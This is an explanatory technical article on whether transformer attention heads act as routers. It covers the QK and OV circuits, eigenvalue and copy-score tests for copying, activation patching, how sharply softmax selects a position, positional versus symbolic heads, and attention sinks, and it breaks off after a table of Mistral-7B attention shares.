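# Attention heads as routers: copying, entity tracking and subject-verb agreement in language models

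## How an attention head works, and what it means to call it a router

Most of the language models behind today's AI assistants are transformers, neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next piece of it. A transformer stacks many layers of two kinds of component. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position in the text separately. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another.

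Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how models work internally, often describe attention heads as routers. A router directs a message to its destination without changing it. On this view, a head that helps a language model write "Mary" a second time locates the first "Mary" and brings the name forward, much as a pointer in a computer program gives access to whatever is stored at an address. Arithmetic can partly show how well this description fits copying, pronouns, keeping track of objects and verb agreement, but the rest requires experiments.

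### From tokens to logits

Models take in text as tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer ones, or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed, with about 50,000 entries in the small models that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes. The same word can be split differently depending on what comes before it. "Ralph" with a space in front of it can be a single token, but straight after an opening quotation mark it splits into "R" and "alph".

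An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each attention head and MLP layer then reads the stream and adds its result back in. A component can remove earlier information only by adding its negative. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything added so far, and researchers can ask what each term contributed.

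At the top of the stack, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the last vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total to give probabilities. Only differences between logits affect these probabilities, so experiments usually track a logit difference, which is the logit for the right token minus the logit for a chosen wrong one. After "The keys", that might be the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". A difference of 3 makes the right token about twenty times as probable as the wrong one.

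An MLP layer multiplies the stream at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the usual division of labour: attention primarily routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, instead describe attention layers as both moving and processing information. How well the routing account holds depends on how much processing these layers do.

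### One head, written out

Take a single head at position i, and write x_j for the residual stream at position j. Three learned matrices act on the stream. W_Q produces a query at position i, W_K produces a key at each position j, and W_V produces a value at each position j. The dot product of the query with a key is the score for that pair of positions. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

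A = softmax(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)

(Working models also divide the scores by a constant, and they block every position to the right of i, so a head reads only from its own position and earlier ones.) The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_O:

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The residual stream can be viewed as a table with one row per position. In that formula, the weights A mix information across rows but not within them, while the product W_O W_V applies the same matrix to each row separately. Elhage and colleagues call the first operation the QK circuit, because W_Q and W_K determine where the head reads. They call the second the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes given where it reads.

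A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose three positions hold vectors that W_O W_V turns into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the head's weights on them are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The output is

0.90 × (1, 0) + 0.08 × (0, 1) + 0.02 × (1, 1) = (0.92, 0.10)

which is nearly what the head would have written had it read the first position alone. Now exchange the first two weights, and the output becomes (0.10, 0.92). Alternatively, leave the weights as they were and give the head an OV matrix that swaps the two coordinates. The output is (0.10, 0.92) again. One of these heads read a different place and the other altered what it read, and nobody could tell them apart from the output.

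This split causes errors in one-layer models. Elhage and colleagues found heads that make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Such a head must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at", because the OV circuit's output depends on "keep", not on whether the current word is "in" or "at". The researchers often saw such errors.

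A head can move only part of the information at a position, because its value vector typically has 64 or 128 entries, far fewer than the residual stream.

### Holding the pattern still

Softmax makes a head nonlinear, but all of the nonlinearity sits in A. Elhage and colleagues build a thought experiment on this. Run a model and record the attention pattern of every head. Then run it again and paste in the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In a model that has attention heads and no MLP layers, every remaining step is an addition or a multiplication by a fixed matrix, so the logits are now a linear function of the tokens. With one layer, the whole model comes to

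logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j

where h runs over the heads and t_j is a vector with a 1 in the slot for token j and 0 everywhere else. The opening term is the current token's own effect on what follows it, as when "Barack" raises "Obama". Each of the others is what one head brought from one position. More layers add products of patterns and products of OV matrices, and the function stays linear.

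Layer normalisation complicates this slightly. Before a component reads the stream, the model subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The division depends on the input, but it scales all the contributions in a vector by the same number, so it doesn't change their relative sizes at that point. MLP layers are a much bigger exception, since their nonlinear step acts on the content itself and they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The argument therefore covers only the attention part of a model.

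Another limitation of freezing the attention weights is that it shows where information flows but not why. Recent tools that trace computations feature by feature have the same limitation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image generator, stores the attention weights, treats them as constants, and leaves their causes to future work. Kamath and colleagues and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) study those causes by looking for the features in queries and keys that together produce a high attention score.

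### Three claims inside the routing account

To call a head a router is to make three claims at once, and they need different evidence.

1. Selection and content are separable: where a head reads and what it does with the material are distinct factors.
2. Selection is nearly discrete: the head puts most of its weight on one position, or on a few.
3. Content arrives unchanged: the head delivers what it found.

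Separability follows from the formula for any standard head, even one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that trained models work like programs. It also doesn't make the two circuits fully independent, because they read the same stream, training shapes them together, and in deeper layers the attention pattern depends on what earlier heads have moved.

Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every head blends information from different tokens at least slightly. We have to measure the weights to find out whether they are typically closer to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, which looks like a choice of one token, or to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which looks like an average.

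Whether content arrives unchanged is also an empirical question, and some heads clearly change it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes heads that, in a problem about opposites, move information about "large" from one position to another, while their OV circuit linearly transforms it into the representation of "small". These heads select a position as a router should, but they alter the content. Other cases depend on what counts as content. In models somewhat larger than their toy ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. These heads copy some of a word's properties rather than the word itself, but making a verb agree with its subject requires only the relevant property.

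People who compare heads to pointers often call the operation symbolic, meaning that it works whatever the symbol is. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, compare this to computer memory, where the mechanism for fetching a value is separate from the value, so the same routine works for every value. If W_O W_V behaves like the identity on the part of the space that represents names, it will copy every name represented there, including names that were rare in training. It is a lookup table if it only maps a few particular directions to a few others.

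Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer that first relied on a shortcut and later learned something closer to a general rule. They gave it 17-line programs made of assignments such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, with a final line asking for the value of one variable. For a long stretch of training it got 56 per cent right, mostly by answering with a number from the first or second line, where answers tended to be. Later it passed 99.9 per cent on chains of up to four steps. The team then changed the number at the start of a chain and traced the new number through specific heads, step by step, to the output. The model kept part of the shortcut, however, and often still moved the number directly to the end when the answer was on the first line. The test programs were new to the model but the ten digits in them were not, so the result is stronger evidence that the model can handle new arrangements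 of symbols than that it can handle new symbols.

### Why an attention pattern does not establish a cause

Attention patterns are easy to plot, and for some years researchers treated the plots as explanations of what a model had done. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention works as an explanation in recurrent networks, an older design, with an attention layer on top. In one example, the network judged a film review negative while attending heavily to the word "waste". When they moved the attention to entirely different words, such as "was", the prediction stayed the same. Across film reviews, attention weights agreed only loosely with gradient-based measures of each word's importance (a rank correlation of about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement).

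Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the rest. They argued that a network computes attention weights with components trained together with the rest of the network, so swapping in arbitrary weights, one review at a time, doesn't show that a trained model would ever use them. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. Some of the tasks, they found, hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, uniform weights scored 0.960 and learned weights 0.964. They also trained a whole rival model to attend elsewhere and used its attention weights in a simpler network. That network usually did worse than it did with the original weights, scoring 0.700 rather than 0.905 on film reviews, though the two were level on one medical dataset.

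Their reply defends attention weights against the charge of being arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the weights cause the model's output. A detail in Jain and Wallace's results suggests why. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that encodes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. A recurrent network mixes neighbouring words into the vector at each position before attention is applied, so the weight on a position doesn't measure attention to that word alone. Transformers have the same problem from the second layer on, because x_j by then includes information that earlier heads moved there.

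A head takes A_ij W_O W_V x_j from position j, but the attention pattern shows only the first factor, A_ij. Heads often attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches, and the value vector there tends to be small, so a weight of 0.95 may add almost nothing to the head's output. This is why Elhage and colleagues scale their plots by the length of the value vector. Even these plots don't show whether later parts of the model use that output.

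### Ablation, patching and path patching

To find out what a head contributes, researchers intervene on it and measure how the model's behavior changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how the dispute over attention led researchers to this method. They review early findings that removing some heads with high average attention weights barely hurt performance, while removing some less conspicuous heads hurt it considerably.

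Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They instead replaced the head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar and unrelated names. The average keeps the information that the head is delivering a name, but not which name.

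Patching is more precise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one component. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing that component's output with the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and about landmarks, so any movement comes from the part of the model that handles which landmark it is. A patch from an Italian version of the sentence would pick out components that track the language.

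Putting an activation from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting the original activation into the altered run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree when either of two heads can do the same job, because removing one then changes little. Wang and colleagues found heads that start copying names only after the usual name-copying heads are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such compensation restores about 70 per cent of the lost effect, which usually leaves a detectable change. A small effect from ablating a head is therefore poor evidence that the head does nothing.

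An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what one component sends to another. The receiving end can be a head's queries, keys or values, so experiments can test selection and content separately. If we patch only a router's values, it should keep reading the same position but deliver the changed content. Patching only its queries should make it read a different position and deliver the unchanged content found there. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method to any set of routes through a network in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). They describe the result as localisation, because it finds which routes matter for a behaviour on a given set of texts but doesn't identify the computation along them. For example, the value route can matter both for a head that copies a word and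 for one that replaces it with its opposite, and telling them apart requires looking at what the OV matrix does.

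## How to tell whether a head copies what it reads

Strictly speaking, no standard attention head copies what it reads unchanged. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the product W_O W_V, or W_OV for short, is typically a 768-by-768 matrix, but the narrow value vector limits its rank to 64. It therefore maps at least 704 dimensions of the residual stream to zero, and may change the direction of whatever remains. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports weak signs that heads attending to the previous token divide the work between them. They seem to read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones. If so, each head copies only part of the information at the previous token.

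A head can be built to copy exactly. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on logic problems and tested them on symbols that had never appeared in training. They added a "copy attention" head because they reasoned that it may be hard to carry an arbitrary token's embedding through many MLP layers. The head has no value or output matrix and delivers the original embeddings, weighted by attention. But they found that the unembedding vectors of unseen tokens collapse to nearly the same vector during training, so even when a head delivers the right embedding, the model can't distinguish between several new symbols in its output. Whether a token gets copied therefore depends on W_E and W_U as well as on the head.

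### What counts as copying

In the strictest sense, called token copying, a head copies if attending to a token raises that token's own logit. For example, when such a head attends to "Mary", it makes "Mary" more likely to come next.

Feature copying is a looser kind of copying, in which the head passes on one property of a word, such as its number, gender or tense. Elhage and colleagues saw heads of this kind moving mixtures of these properties in larger models, and gave them as the reason for thinking copying "more complex" than it first appears. A head that reads "keys" and passes on only "plural" can help the model choose "are" without making "keys" any more likely.

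A head can also re-encode what it reads, writing the information in a form meant for a later component rather than for the output. Suppose a head moves information about the word at position 5 to position 6. If it wrote that information in the same form as position 6's own word, later components would confuse the two. Elhage and colleagues suspect that models often store information about other tokens in separate subspaces of the residual stream. Re-encoding can preserve all the relevant information without changing the original token's logit. Wang and colleagues found heads that pass on an earlier word's position instead of the word itself.

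A head that re-encodes "large" and a head that turns it into "small" both apply a linear map that changes the vector, so the OV matrix alone can't show whether a head preserves content. That depends on how the rest of the model uses the head's output. The content is preserved if a later component recovers "the previous word was large", but not if the output layer makes "small" more likely. Every test therefore has to include something that reads the head's output.

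### Skip-trigrams and the expanded matrix

For token copying, the obvious reader is the unembedding matrix. The matrix to examine is the one in each head's term of the one-layer formula,

M = W_U W_OV W_E

with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The column for "Mary" lists what the head would add to every logit if it gave "Mary" all its attention. A similar product of W_E with the query and key matrices gives an attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens.

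In a one-layer model without MLP layers, these two tables describe a head almost completely. Together they yield skip-trigrams, patterns made of an earlier token, a gap, the current token and the next one, such as "keep … in mind". Similarly, if "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", the next token is more likely to be "nes", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models devote a very large share of their capacity to copying. The OV circuit makes the token that the head reads more likely to come next and, to a lesser extent, similar tokens too. The QK circuit limits where this copying happens by attending only to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one.

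Tokenisation can make copying harder to detect. When the current token is the fragment "R", some heads attend back to " Ralph", with its leading space, and raise the logit of "alph". This helps the model repeat the word using different tokens, but a test that checks only whether the head raises the logit of " Ralph" would count it as a failure.

### Eigenvalues and the diagonal

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarized it using its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens, v, for which Mv = λv, so the head turns that combination of tokens into λ times the same combination of logits. When the eigenvalue λ is positive, tokens whose entries in v share a sign raise one another's logits. Usually v has both positive and negative entries, so the tokens form two sets, such as singular and plural words, and reading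 a token from one set raises that set's logits and lowers the other's.

The summary statistic is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. It equals 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue is positive, and it should be near 0 for a random matrix, whose eigenvalues are negative as often as positive and in many cases complex. Computing it takes little work, even though M is large. A product AB has the same nonzero eigenvalues as BA, so one can use the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O instead of M.

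By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, which matched what the researchers saw when they read the weights directly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a follow-up, found that the statistic correlates well with a score based on what heads actually do, again in small models without MLP layers. Some heads don't fall clearly on either side. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer model with two heads, one of which is a plain copying head. In the other, half of the eigenvalues are positive real numbers and half are complex with negative real parts.

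However, positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, as two small matrices show. The first is the expanded matrix of a head with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and its rows are (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Each column shows how the head changes the logits after reading one token. After reading A, it adds 3 to A's logit and subtracts 1 from B's. After reading B, it does the reverse. The eigenvalues are both positive, 4 for the combination (1, −1) and 2 for (1, 1), and the head copies both tokens.

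Now take a head with rows (−1, −2) and (4, 5). The diagonal sums to 4 and the determinant is (−1)(5) − (−2)(4) = 3, so the eigenvalues solve

λ² − 4λ + 3 = 0

which gives 1 and 3. Both are positive again. But the first column is (−1, 4), so after reading A the head lowers A and raises B. The second column is (−2, 5), so after reading B it also lowers A and raises B. This head promotes B whatever it reads.

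The eigenvalues are misleading because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (1, −2), are only about 18 degrees apart, whereas those of the other matrix are perpendicular. Token A is 2(1, −1) − (1, −2). The matrix leaves the first term unchanged and triples the second, which gives 2(1, −1) − 3(1, −2) = (−1, 4). Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases. They describe a matrix with positive eigenvalues as "copying on average" and treat the statistic as strong evidence but not proof.

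Two other tests check tokens one at a time. Each entry on the diagonal of M is a token's effect on its own logit, so a copying head should have a mostly positive diagonal. This test is weak, because a token could raise its own logit by 1 and another token's by 5. A stricter test counts how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. The table applies both tests to the two heads above and to a third that copies only grammatical number. The third head's vocabulary is "dog", "dogs", "cat" and "cats". It adds 1 to the logit of every word that matches the number of the word it reads and subtracts 1 from the rest.

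| Test | Rows (3, −1) and (−1, 3) | Rows (−1, −2) and (4, 5) | Copies number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue statistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens that raise their own logit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Tokens that raise themselves most | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

The eigenvalue statistic can't distinguish these heads. The number-copying head fails the strictest test because reading "dogs" raises the score for "cats" exactly as much as the score for "dogs", but that head may be just what the model needs to choose a verb.

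The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of its eigenvalues. *ReDeEP* (2024), which studies models that answer from supplied documents, uses the trace to avoid computing eigenvalues in large models and takes a positive trace as a sign that most of them are positive. This shortcut adds a weakness, because one large positive eigenvalue can outweigh many small negative ones. The head that always promotes B would also pass, because its trace is 4.

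### Copy scores

Wang and colleagues used a more direct test on GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 12-layer model from 2019. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, to simulate the head attending only to that name. They converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. A head's copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples in which it was. The heads that supply the name in the task they studied scored above 95 per cent, while an average head scored below 20 per cent.

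Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this kind of scoring to 20 relations in six models. For each relation, they collected pairs of tokens and measured how often the second token ranks near the top of the expanded matrix's scores for the first. For copying, the two tokens are the same. They count a head as implementing a relation if the second token ranks near the top for at least 15 per cent of the pairs, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. A head they classify as copying may therefore fail to copy most tokens.

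They also checked the scores against behaviour. In Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded what each head wrote at the last word. The scores computed from weights correlated with these outputs at 0.95 for copying names and 0.73 for copying tokens in general. In a separate test, zeroing the heads with the highest name-copying scores cut accuracy on name-copying prompts from 1.00 to 0.24, while zeroing random heads left it at 1.00. For general copying, accuracy fell only to 0.68.

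*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison for a GPT-2 Small head that lowers the logits of the tokens it reads. Based on the weights, 84.70 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary should be among the ten whose logits the head lowers most when it reads them. On web text, this was true in 78.24 per cent of the cases where the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention.

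### What the weights leave out

The formula W_U W_OV W_E assumes that a head reads a raw token embedding, which is true only in the first layer of a standard transformer. McDougall and colleagues deleted the raw embedding from GPT-2 Small's residual stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output. The model's average prediction error barely changed, falling from 3.047 to 3.044. Later heads evidently get the token's identity from the MLP layer's output rather than from the raw embedding.

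This is why both the copy score and the suppression test start after the first MLP layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the resulting product the "effective OV circuit". This corrects for only one MLP layer, but a head near the top of a model reads a stream that many more have altered. For example, if an MLP layer has already added "France" at the position of "Paris", a head that outputs "France" is copying what it read, even though the model as a whole has transformed the word. A test that starts from the embedding of "Paris" would misclassify this head.

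The expanded matrix describes what a head would write if it attended to a single token, but not where the head actually attends. In Elhelo and Geva's tests, the correlation for heads that map a word to its last letter was 0.67 when the researchers forced each head to attend only to that word. It fell to 0.36 when the heads could also attend to the rest of the prompt. The drop was small for copying.

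Even partial weights can help identify copying heads. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small character-level language models. Kundu withheld the embedding and unembedding matrices, so Claude couldn't compute M. In all 15 runs, Claude's list of copying heads included the one identified by measurement. This is a lenient standard, because a list that also contains several wrong heads still meets it.

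### Swapping the value at the source

The stronger test is causal. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, applied it to Pythia, a family of openly released research models. Their test sentences name Mary once and John twice, then break off where "Mary" should follow. They chose a set of heads that seemed to push the model towards "John" and replaced only those heads' value vectors at the first "John" with vectors from a sentence that had a different name there. They left the text and the second "John" unchanged.

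In every model tested, the swap lowered the logit of "John" and raised that of the substituted name, as expected if the heads copy what they read. If they merely favoured whichever name appears twice, the swap should have made no difference.

A swap can expose errors that decoding the weights would miss. Dahiya and Blondin warn that a head's output can look like copying when decoded, even though the decoded direction doesn't drive the behaviour. They had seen a similar problem in models that, early in training, wrongly preferred the repeated name. Removing a direction from which they could tell that a name was repeated made the models' preference worse.

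Swapping in another word's value vector shows copying only if that word's own logit rises, since a head that turns words into their opposites would also respond to the swap. Later components recompute after the swap, so one of them may cause the rise by decoding information that the head re-encoded. The swap is therefore useful for studying heads that never write to the logits directly, but telling whether the head itself raised the logit requires a separate test of the OV circuit. For feature copying, the choice of substitute matters most. If a head passes on only number, replacing the value vector for "keys" with the one for "key" should change the verb, but replacing it with the one for "doors" should not.

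## How sharply heads select a position

Even a head that copies perfectly outputs a blend of several positions unless one position gets nearly all of its attention. How much attention the top position gets depends on how far its score exceeds the others and on how many other positions there are.

### How much of a lead one position needs

Suppose a head can read n positions. One has score s, and the other n − 1 all score lower by g. Softmax gives the first position the weight

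e^s / (e^s + (n − 1)e^(s − g)) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g))

With 1,000 positions, a lead of 5 gives a weight of about 0.13, and a lead of 10 gives about 0.96. A lead of 5 makes the first position 148 times as heavy as any single competitor, but the 999 competitors together still outweigh it by nearly seven to one. Longer texts make this worse:

| Positions | Lead of 5 | Lead of 10 | Lead of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
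| 100 | 0.60 | 0.996 | over 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | over 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

To receive half the attention among n positions, a position must score ln(n − 1) higher than the others, if the others all score the same. This lead is 6.9 for 1,000 positions and 13.8 for a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives nearly the same rule, with the lead measured from the average score of the other positions. If those scores vary, the lead over their average must be larger, because after exponentiation a few high scores add more to the total than the low scores take away.

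In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that in any standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, every attention weight must shrink towards zero as the text grows. This happens because a head's scores stay within limits that don't depend on the text's length. The researchers also trained a head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It chose sharply on sets of that size, but its weights spread out as the researchers kept doubling the number of items.

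The length at which this starts to matter, which the proof doesn't specify, depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores, because the spread limits how far one position's score can exceed the others. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average spread was 5.69 in Google's Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. By the formula above, a head with a typical spread can't give any one token more than about 8 per cent of its attention at the end of the file. But the largest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which would allow 99.8 per cent, so some heads can still be almost discrete at this length.

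Training gives heads little reason to build up a larger lead than they need. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derived how the loss changes with each attention score:

∂L/∂s_ij = A_ij (b_ij − average b)

Here b_ij is the rate at which the loss rises as attention to position j increases, and the average is weighted by attention. Once one position holds nearly all the weight, its b_ij is close to the average, so the gradient almost vanishes. A head trained on short texts can therefore stop learning before that position's score exceeds the others by enough to work on long texts.

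### Hard attention as the limit

Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or divides it equally if several tie. Softmax approaches hard attention as the gaps between scores grow. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, bound the total difference between the softmax and hard attention weights by 2n e^(−β), where n is the number of positions and β is the gap between the top score and the next lower score. For 1,000 positions and a gap of 10, the bound is 0.091, and the actual difference in the example above is 0.087.

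Multiplying the query and key matrices by a constant c multiplies every gap by c², so scaling up the weights can turn a hard-attention model into a softmax model. In many earlier theoretical constructions, the gaps shrank as the text grew, so the weights would have had to become unrealistically large. Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this by restricting queries and keys to the values −1, 0 and 1. Their models can still simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, up to a chosen number of steps if they write out intermediate steps. Each head needs to retrieve only one token at a time. Discrete routing is therefore enough for very general computation, though the proof doesn't show that training would find such a solution.

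Switching a trained model to hard attention can also cause errors because, as Veličković and colleagues point out, the wrong item sometimes has the highest score. Hard attention then discards the right item entirely, while a soft average still includes some of it.

Other fixes keep attention soft but make it depend less on length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers multiplying the scores by s log n, where s is a tuned constant. This changes e^(−g) in the weight formula to n^(−sg), so the target's weight rises with length whenever sg is greater than 1. Another option is to shortlist documents first, which reduces n. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. If k positions score equally high and the rest are far enough below, each of the k keeps a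 weight of 1/k regardless of text length.

### Selecting by position or by content

Two heads may both attend to the previous word, one because it is the previous word and the other because it is a noun. Their attention patterns look the same until someone moves the words. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turned this into a test. A head is positional on a given text if its scores stay where they are when the words change places, and symbolic if its scores move with the words. ("Symbolic" here means only that the head selects by content. It doesn't mean that the head works for every possible symbol.)

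In practice, they swap two blocks of text and record the average attention on each block before and after. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the old and new pairs of weights, listed in the order the blocks appear. The symbolic score is the same, but with the old pair reversed. Suppose the first block had a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. If the first and second positions still have those weights after the swap, the head's positional score is 1 and its symbolic score is 0.47. If the weights change to 0.2 and 0.8, the two scores are the other way round. The final scores average over many swaps, counting those between blocks with very different attention more heavily.

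A head that gives 0.5 of its attention to each block scores 1 on both the positional and symbolic measures. Urrutia and colleagues proved that only a head that spreads its attention evenly can do this, because its attention scores must ignore both content and position. When a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma read a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, early heads tended to be positional and later ones symbolic. Some tasks need both kinds of information. In a simple one-layer model, a purely positional or purely symbolic head can't find the most recent occurrence of a repeated symbol, because it would need content to identify the occurrences and position to tell which is the latest.

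In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained small models on two tasks with the same structure. In the number task, each number gives the distance to jump back. For the sequence p q r s 3 1 2, the final 2 leads to the 3, which leads to q, the answer. In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters, and if the second is a letter, it leads to the earlier pair that starts with that letter. For C2 F5 DC AF GD, the last pair leads to DC, which leads to C2. Training sequences had 17 tokens and needed one to four jumps. The models had 12 layers with one head each.

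Accuracy peaked only after the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter task used only symbolic heads. In the number task, positional heads made the jumps and symbolic heads carried the answer up through the remaining layers. Selecting the right position is not always enough to move anything. In one example, heads in two successive layers attended to the right place but copied nothing, because a number was still there. The next layer's head attended to the same place and copied the answer, which an earlier step had since put there.

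The researchers then added irrelevant tokens before the passage containing the answer. On the letter task, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length. On the number task, the model barely handled longer texts.

The paper's explanation starts from rotary encoding, which many language models use to represent position. Rotary encoding rotates pairs of numbers in the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position. The paper's simplest positional head uses a single rotation rate, so n positions have to share one circle. As n grows, some of them must end up close together, so the gap between the two highest scores can be at most 2π²/n², which is 0.07 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100. A symbolic head only has to distinguish letters, and the alphabet doesn't grow with the text. It can use a slow rotation, or none. Real models combine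 many rotation rates, so the exact bound applies only to the simple construction.

Larger models showed a similar difference on one-jump versions of the tasks. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored below 0.1 on the number task at 100 tokens and above 0.65 on the letter task. Urrutia and colleagues didn't examine these models' internals, so other difficulties with counting could also explain the gap.

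### Attention sinks

Because the weights must add up to one, a head can't attend to nothing. The default token that many heads fall back on is usually the first one in the text, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that, because its value vector is close to zero, the sink works as a volume control:

head output ≈ (1 − weight on the sink) × (weighted average of the other values)

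When a head puts a weight of 0.95 on the sink, its output is only a twentieth of full strength, but its attention pattern looks like a nearly perfect choice of one position. Inactive heads can therefore score as excellent routers on measures of sharpness that include sinks.

Heads can also be inactive without attending to the first token. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of detecting inactive heads in 14 models. For each input, they set the flagged heads' outputs to zero and checked the model's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam. On average, they could remove more than 12 per cent of heads while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. The size of a head's output identified inactive heads better than its attention weights did. Different heads were inactive on different inputs,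 so the result doesn't mean that 12 per cent of heads are useless. The researchers cite earlier work on a head in Llama-2-7B that was inactive on Wikipedia text but mattered on code.

Developers have tried giving heads a more direct way to abstain. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding a learned score that competes for attention but corresponds to no token. Some heads used it, but others kept attending to the first token, and the developers left it out of their final design. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that a learned gate on the head's output can serve the same purpose.

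### What one model's heads read

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. At 102,400 reading positions, Oskin sorted each head's attention by where it landed relative to the current token, then pooled the results.

The shares leave out sinks, which Oskin defined broadly: the marker at the start of the text, the first 64 positions of each passage, newlines, and any token that drew more than 5 per cent of a passage's attention. Together these took 60 per cent of all attention. The rest divided as follows:

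| Where the attention landed | Share outside sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–64 tokens back | 19.1% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words, such as articles, at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Induction: the token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| Induction, matched on the model's internal state instead | 1.7% |
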